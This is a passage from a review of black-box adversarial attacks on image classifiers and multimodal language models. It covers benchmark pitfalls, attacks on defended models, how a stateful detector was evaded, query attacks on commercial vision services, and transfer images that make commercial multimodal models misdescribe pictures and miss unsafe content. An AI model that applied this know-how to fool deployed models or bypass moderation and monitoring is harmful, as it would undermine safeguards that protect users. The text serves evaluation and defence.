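A low average can also mislead by making a target look safe. Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the available adversarial examples fooled the target. This success rate averaged 64.5%, even after they excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or had seen all its manipulated training images. Depending on the target, 30 or 40 surrogates remained, and with two attacks they gave 60 or 80 candidates for each image. An attacker would have to train all those surrogates and then try the candidates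 on the target one by one. The 64.5% is therefore better read as the result of a label-only attack with up to 80 queries than as a rate of pure transfer.

### Large bounds and untargeted goals

Most transfer tests count any wrong class as a success and let each pixel value change by up to 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that this protocol overstates transfer. They repeated seven attacks with a tighter bound and with specific target classes, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 500 images that every model classified correctly. The table gives the average success rate on three other ordinary networks.

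| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

With the tighter bound, OPS still fooled its own surrogate on 96.4% of images, so the drop from 71.9% to 14.3% is a loss of transfer, not a failure of the attack itself. BFA also falls from second place to fourth and MEF rises from fourth to second, though the gaps between them are small.

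Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that large perturbations spoil an image's content, which would lower any model's accuracy whether or not the models share a weakness. The table doesn't establish this, because a tighter bound also weakens genuine transfer. Plain PGD fooled the targets on only 6.2% of images at 16/255, so size alone doesn't make a perturbation that large harmful. A better test would add each perturbation to a different image, which keeps the distortion but removes most of what the attacker fitted to the original.

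Changing only the surrogate improved on plain PGD by more than any specialised attack in their table. With an adversarially trained Swin-B in place of the ordinary ResNet-50, PGD averaged 78.5% at 16/255. This average covers slightly different targets from the ResNet-50 average, but on ViT-B alone the rate rose from 3.0% to 71.4%. Tests that always use an ordinary ResNet-50 may therefore measure mainly how well an attack makes up for a poor surrogate.

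The same experiments are relevant to the dispute over robust surrogates. With a perturbation bound of 4/255, PGD examples made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images, while at 16/255, examples made on the robust Swin-B fooled it on 79.0%. Because the surrogates also differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound, but it fits the view that robust surrogates work well against ordinary targets only when the permitted change is large.

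### Rankings under a common protocol

Benchmarks that run many attacks in the same code remove some of these differences, and several published improvements then disappear. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues found that MCGAttack was the best score-based attack, but P-RGF, from 2019, came close to it and beat the later CGAttack and BASES. They also found that most score-based attacks published before 2022 improved either the success rate or the number of queries, but not both. They don't name SWITCH or GFCS among the surrogate-based attacks, so the benchmark can't confirm the large improvements over P-RGF reported in the papers that introduced those two attacks.

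Transfer attacks show the same pattern. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM failed to beat an older attack, VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using others computed nearby. VMI-FGSM's success rate averaged 48.8% on the 12 models other than the surrogate, about 14 points more than the better of the two newer attacks. DEM, which combines several random resizings, is one of the oldest attacks that transform the image. Six of the 15 later image-transformation attacks transferred less well than DEM to those 12 models. Wang, Ge and colleagues say one cause is that the papers introducing several image-transformation attacks compared them with gradient-based attacks, which are generally weaker.

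The benchmarks sometimes rank attacks differently, however. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, BlackboxBench puts SIA, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, clearly ahead of DRA in untargeted attacks. In the other benchmark, DRA leads SIA by 88% to 81% on the ordinary models other than the surrogate, and by 82% to 52% on the defended ones. The size of the bound may be one reason, since Zheng and colleagues found that DRA needs a larger perturbation than most attacks to do well, and Wang, Ge and colleagues allowed 16/255 throughout.

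Success rates can also differ widely between seemingly near-identical tests. OPS attacks made on a ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer on 90.6% of images in the benchmark but 65.0% in tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, although they used the benchmark's code, the same bound and images from the same collection. They excluded images that any of the models already misclassified, but this probably explains only a few points of the gap, since the weakest attack in the benchmark fooled its transformer on only 7.5% of images. The rest may come from differences between the trained networks.

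Even under a common protocol, the choice of test conditions can favour some attacks over others. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ bounds, including attacks designed for only one of them. Among the untargeted attacks that change how the gradient is computed, PGN was best under $\ell_\infty$, while an attack based on the same correction as VMI-FGSM was best under $\ell_2$.

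### Queries and computing time that nobody counts

Published query counts normally begin with the attack on each image, but some attacks query the target before that. Substitute training is the oldest example, and LeBA is a more recent one. Before the main test, Lord and colleagues ran LeBA on 1,000 other images so that its surrogate could learn from the target's outputs. LeBA's median of 8 queries on VGG-16 excludes the queries from that run.

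If an attack spends $C$ queries on preparation and then $q$ on each image, its full cost per image over $N$ images is

$$q + \frac{C}{N}$$

SimBA++, which is LeBA without the updates to the surrogate, had a median of 30 queries on VGG-16. If LeBA's preparation also took 30 queries per image, or 30,000 in all, and the medians are typical, LeBA would use 38 queries per image over 1,000 images, more than SimBA++. It would have to attack about 1,360 images before its total, including preparation, fell to that of SimBA++.

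Choosing settings can use queries too. Lord and colleagues picked GFCS's step length by trying several values on separate images, but on the same three networks they later attacked. They used one value for all three, which limits the advantage gained from tuning on the targets. An attacker facing a single unknown target would have to spend queries on a similar search, tune on other models, or accept an untested value.

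Query counts don't include computing time. Zheng and colleagues found that, among transfer attacks, those that fine-tune the surrogate did best as a group but needed more computation. MCGAttack took 19 hours to train, long enough for an attacker to send almost seven million queries at ten milliseconds each. The training is worthwhile if queries are expensive or limited in number, but not if the attacker is mainly short of time.

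### Do these tests need to be realistic?

One reply to these complaints is that benchmarks are meant to compare algorithms, not to predict real attacks. Lord and colleagues take roughly this position. They call it controversial whether a real attacker would have both the target's scores and a good surrogate, and say they are agnostic. They are more interested in what easy transfer shows about how similar the networks are.

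The reply holds for preparation and advantages that affect every attack equally. If all the attacks in a test use the same pretrained ResNet-152, the computation used to train it doesn't affect which one needs fewer queries. But the reply doesn't justify giving one attack better settings than another, or leaving out preparation that only one of them needs. The deepfake results also show that the gap between two algorithms can depend heavily on the surrogate, so even a test meant only to compare algorithms needs more than one kind of surrogate.

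The reply also rules out some conclusions people draw from these tests. Someone who treats benchmarks purely as comparisons can't cite GFCS's median of six queries on VGG-16 as the number needed to attack a deployed system. That figure describes an undefended target that returns all its scores and learned from the same data as the surrogate. Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench partly because scattered results had left researchers unsure how serious a threat these attacks are, and realistic conditions matter for judging that threat.

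### The minimum a paper should report

None of these faults is hard to avoid, and most of the remedies need only a few more lines or one more graph. A paper that claims to save queries should give at least the following:

- The bound, its norm and the pixel scale, whether the attack is targeted, and how the count treats images that the target already misclassified.
- The success rate at every number of queries up to the limit, with the number of images and a confidence interval. If there is room for only one average, it should include the failures.
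- The architecture, pretraining and training data of each surrogate and target, with results for at least one surrogate that resembles the target in none of these.
- The settings of every attack and how the researchers chose them, with as much tuning for the rivals as for the new attack, and none of it on the target unless the count includes those queries.
- A strong attack without a surrogate, such as Square Attack when the target returns scores, run on the same images.
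- All queries used to train or adapt a surrogate, and the computing time for preparation and for each image.

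## Defended, monitored and commercial targets

Most of the query counts so far come from undefended research models that answer every query. A deployed classifier may have gone through adversarial training, and its operator may watch for suspicious queries. Attackers also rarely know how a commercial model was built, which makes it harder to choose a surrogate.

### Leading defended models on ImageNet

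*RobustBlack* compares 13 black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, then tests leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The test used 5,000 ImageNet images, with perturbations of at most 4/255. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's answer, so the model's ordinary errors didn't count.

The table shows the strongest attacks. TREMBA and BASES use both surrogates and queries, LGV uses only a surrogate, and Square Attack uses only queries. All the surrogates were ordinary models. The table also includes AutoAttack, which has access to the target's weights, for comparison. Swin-L is a large transformer that combines adversarial training with heavy data augmentation and pretraining.

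| Attack | Surrogates | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 1 | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA | 4 | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 10 | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | 0 | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 0 | – | 43.8% | 26.0% |

On the ordinary model, the two combined attacks beat Square Attack. On the defended models, Square Attack succeeded more than four times as often as either of them. With ordinary surrogates, then, the advantage of combining transfer with queries disappeared. (Square Attack's 79.0% is less certain than the other figures, because the paper also gives 79% as its rate with a bound of 16/255 and twice as many queries.)

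Even with four times as many queries, both combined attacks did far worse on the defended ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. In another test, which probably used a larger bound, doubling the queries raised TREMBA's success rate on the defended model from 32.7% to 37.8%, but raised that of BASES, which can only reweight its surrogates, from 13.8% to 14.1%.

Adversarial examples for the defended models still exist, as AutoAttack's results show. The black-box attacks just didn't find most of them.

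A model's ranking against AutoAttack was a fair guide to how well it resisted black-box attacks, with one exception. The model that best resisted AutoAttack combined a defended classifier with an ordinary one, but it was less robust than models with plain adversarial training against seven of the black-box attacks, all surrogate-based. *RobustBlack* suggests that the ordinary classifier was too similar to the attackers' surrogates.

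### Matching the surrogate to the defence

The same researchers then replaced the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture. For BASES, they also added a defended Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L. The next table shows the effect on BASES and on GHOST, a transfer attack that randomly alters the surrogate's internal connections to imitate many networks.

| Target | Surrogates | GHOST | BASES |
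|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 49.4% | 81.1% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Defended Swin-L | Ordinary | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Defended Swin-L | Robust | 8.2% | 12.6% |

Averaged across all the attacks, robust surrogates raised the success rate on defended targets by about 6.4 percentage points and lowered it on the ordinary ResNet-50 by about 35 points. This agrees with what Fenaux and colleagues found with similarly small bounds.

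With robust surrogates, BASES overtook Square Attack on Swin-L, by 12.6% to 8.7%. Combining transfer with queries can therefore still help against a strong defence, but BASES had a very favourable surrogate here, because Swin-B came from the same project as Swin-L and used the same kind of defence.

The measured gradients fit these results. Over 1,000 images, the gradients of defended targets had a higher average cosine similarity with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence therefore has to guess which kind of surrogate to use or query the target to find out.

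### Training settings with opposite effects

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, released in November 2025, tests whether ordinary training settings can make a model more robust. The main experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with a perturbation bound of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates trained with default settings, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries.

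The table shows the percentage of images that a single model classified correctly at four learning rates. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step.

| Learning rate | No attack | After transfer attack | After Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the rate made models much more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. The paper's headline gains in robustness, up to 64 points against transfer attacks and 28 against query attacks, come from ensembles whose members trained on separate parts of the data.

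The proposed explanation is that the learning rate affects the curvature of the loss. A high rate makes training overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so the weights tend to settle in a broad one. A low rate lets them settle in a narrow valley. The researchers found that the loss of models from narrower valleys also curves more sharply as the image changes.

Sharper curvature can help an attacker who queries the target. Suppose that the loss has to rise by $c$ for the model to make a mistake. If $g$ is the gradient and $\sigma$ the largest curvature at the image, the required change $\delta$ satisfies

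$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|_2} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|_2^3}$$

If $c = 1$, the gradient has length 10 and the loss has no curvature, the attacker must move the image by at least 0.1. A curvature of 25 halves this guaranteed minimum.

The argument about transfer is that a sharply curved target has gradients that agree less with those of the surrogates, which are usually smoother. The paper's formal limit on transfer doesn't establish this by itself, because the limit gets looser as the target's curvature rises if everything else stays fixed. The argument therefore holds only if gradient similarity falls by enough to outweigh that effect. The researchers measured a fall in similarity, but all ten surrogates used default settings, so the main results don't show how a low-rate target would perform against attacks from surrogates trained the same way.

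A search over 100 combinations of settings found a compromise for a single model, with 87% accuracy before any attack, 51% after transfer and 30% after Square Attack. Adversarial training did much better against both attacks, with about 69% accuracy after transfer and 68% after Square Attack, and its accuracy before any attack was only one point lower. But it takes up to 40 GPU hours per model. Training with the tuned settings takes far less time, although finding them required training 100 models.

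### Detecting similar queries

An operator can also monitor the stream of queries for attacks. A stateful detector stores recent inputs and flags a user who sends many nearly identical ones. Blacklight, one such detector, hashes each image into a fingerprint and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match.

Query attacks such as SignHunter send the classifier many slightly altered copies of one photograph. Honest users seldom need hundreds of answers about the same picture.

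A pure transfer attack leaves no trail of queries. The target receives only the finished image, so the detector has nothing to compare it with. Attacks that combine transfer with queries leave some evidence, but less than attacks that use queries alone, because the surrogate reduces the number of queries they need.

Liu and colleagues, who developed DPAttack, tested Blacklight on ImageNet with its official settings. It detected 95% of the runs of one rival attack and every run of the others. It caught HopSkipJump after nine queries. Making fewer queries can therefore help an attacker avoid detection as well as save money, and a label-only attack that needs hundreds of queries may be stopped before it can make them all.

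DPAttack's inventors also report that a modified version had a detection rate of 0%. They ran this test themselves, against one detector with fixed settings, and designed the modification around the way that detector matches images. The result does show that a detector's success against standard attacks is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows how it works. Looser matching might catch more attacks, but it would also flag more honest users, such as someone submitting successive frames of a video.

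Other defences change the classifier's outputs rather than monitor queries. *RobustBlack* cites defences that add noise to each query to disrupt gradient estimates, and one that alters the returned scores to misdirect score-based attacks. Like stateful detection, these defences leave a gap for transfer attacks, because a transferred image doesn't depend on the target's earlier outputs.

### Query attacks on commercial vision services

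Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, in results published in January 2026. They compared DPAttack with ADBA on images drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set. Their general protocol uses 200 images per target. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per success at a bound of 0.05.

| Service | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83%, 105 | 100%, 20 |
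| Google Cloud Vision | 53%, 28 | 100%, 19 |
| Tencent | 33%, 26 | 75%, 20 |
| Baidu | 65%, 26 | 90%, 20 |

Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018, and at that price 20 queries would cost about five cents. With a bound of 0.1, which makes the changes much easier to see, DPAttack succeeded on at least 97% of images on every service.

The services look easier to attack than an undefended research model. On ResNet-50 with the same bound, DPAttack succeeded on every image but needed 180 queries on average. Part of the difference may arise because general labelling services use many overlapping labels. A small change to a picture of a terrier might move the top label from "dog" to "pet". If the test counted any new top label as a success, some successes would be harmless changes like this one.

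Neither attack uses a surrogate, so the table doesn't show whether transfer would save queries on these services. The figures also describe the services when they were tested, and a provider can change its model without notice.

### Transfer to multimodal models

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports high transfer rates to commercial multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and answer in words. Its attack, O-Attack, tries to make a model describe a source photograph as if it were a different one chosen by the attacker. O-Attack never queries the target model while making the adversarial image.

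The three surrogates are versions of CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors and places matching pairs close together. O-Attack changes the source image so that its vector moves towards those of the chosen photograph and its captions, and away from the source's own captions. Earlier attacks mostly used the vectors from CLIP's last layer. O-Attack averages over several late layers and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates as it runs. It then minimises

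$$-\hat{\mu} + \lambda \hat{\sigma}^2$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the average similarity to the chosen photograph over all surrogates and several crops of the image, and $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the variance of that similarity. (A matching term does the same for the captions.) The variance penalty discourages changes that work on only one surrogate. Without the random switching-off, the average success rate fell from 81.4% to 71.2%.

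The next table gives average success rates on six commercial models. M-Attack, an earlier method, uses the same three surrogates. The best-rival column shows the highest average among the older attacks at each bound.

| Bound | O-Attack | Best rival | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 81.4% | 69.7% | 39.7% |
| 12/255 | 67.3% | 60.2% | 29.7% |
| 8/255 | 47.7% | 34.3% | 12.2% |

O-Attack averaged 77.1% across all ten commercial models in the study at the largest bound, in a test that used 1,000 source images. The rates for individual models at the two smaller bounds are all whole percentages, which suggests that those tests used about 100 images.

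These percentages depend on a loose definition of success. The target model described both the altered image and the chosen photograph, and another language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with any score above 0.5 counted as a success. Nie and colleagues publish the rating model's instructions but don't name the model. They told it to ignore fine details and to give scores from 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave things out.

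In one example, the source image showed a motorboat and the chosen picture showed sheep in a field. Many models described sheep inside a truck or trailer, and several mentioned the boat's Yamaha logo. The attack changed what the models reported but didn't replace the whole scene.

Success rates drop sharply as the threshold for counting an attack as successful rises. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that, at a threshold of 0.8, its own attack had success rates of 17.7% to 54.3% across closed models, compared with 2.1% to 22.4% for M-Attack. At 0.9, M-Attack succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. O-Attack's success rates also fall as the threshold rises, and for many models they approach zero at the strictest settings.

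The attack's success is hard to attribute to lenient judging, because it also worked in two other experiments by Nie and colleagues that don't rely on similarity scores. On questions about pictures, it cut the average accuracy of six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. In a content-moderation test, GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe images fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

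In the main tables, "Gemini 3.1" refers to a preview of the small Flash-Lite version and "Claude 4.6" refers to Sonnet, so the averages don't describe each company's strongest model. One model appears as Grok 4.3 in some tables and Grok 4.1 in others.

Nie and colleagues cite evidence that image attacks on such models can fail to transfer, a 2025 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues titled *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. A jailbreak has to make a model produce something it would normally refuse to, which is probably harder than changing what it recognizes in a picture, so both findings can be right. O-Attack doesn't use the target's answers, so its results don't show how much queries would add to transfer on these models.

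### Choosing surrogates for a security test

Unlike the attackers described here, a defender can compute the model's gradients. AutoAttack, which uses them, found far more adversarial examples on the defended ImageNet models than any black-box attack did, so a white-box test is a sensible place to start. The mixed ensemble in *RobustBlack* shows that a white-box test isn't enough on its own. Transfer and query attacks need separate tests, because the learning-rate experiments show that a model can improve against one while getting worse against the other.

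Transfer attacks are hard to test for because an attacker could use any of countless surrogates. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing them all is infeasible. They propose that defenders test some surrogates that resemble the target and some that don't, in the hope that these expose different weaknesses.

They measure resemblance by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same set of images. Let each row of $X$ hold one network's internal features for an image, let $Y$ hold the other network's, and subtract the average from every column. The linear version of CKA is then

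$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two networks arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if their arrangements are unrelated.

Cox and Bunzel suggest treating a surrogate as similar if its score is about 0.55 or higher and as dissimilar if it is about 0.35 or lower. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, so only those near the ends of this range meet either threshold. A test should use at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, including at least one from each end.

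The proposal is reasonable, but Cox and Bunzel report no experiments to test it. They suggest using regression to turn the test results into a risk estimate but don't work out a model. Also, CKA compares features, while transfer depends on gradients, so two networks could represent images similarly and still respond differently to small changes.

Robust surrogates had gradients closer to those of robust targets even when the architectures differed. This suggests that a defender with an adversarially trained model should also include adversarially trained surrogates, whatever their CKA scores. The deepfake tests by Mamede and colleagues showed that an average over surrogates can make a model look safe, so the defender should also report the share of images for which at least one surrogate's attack works.
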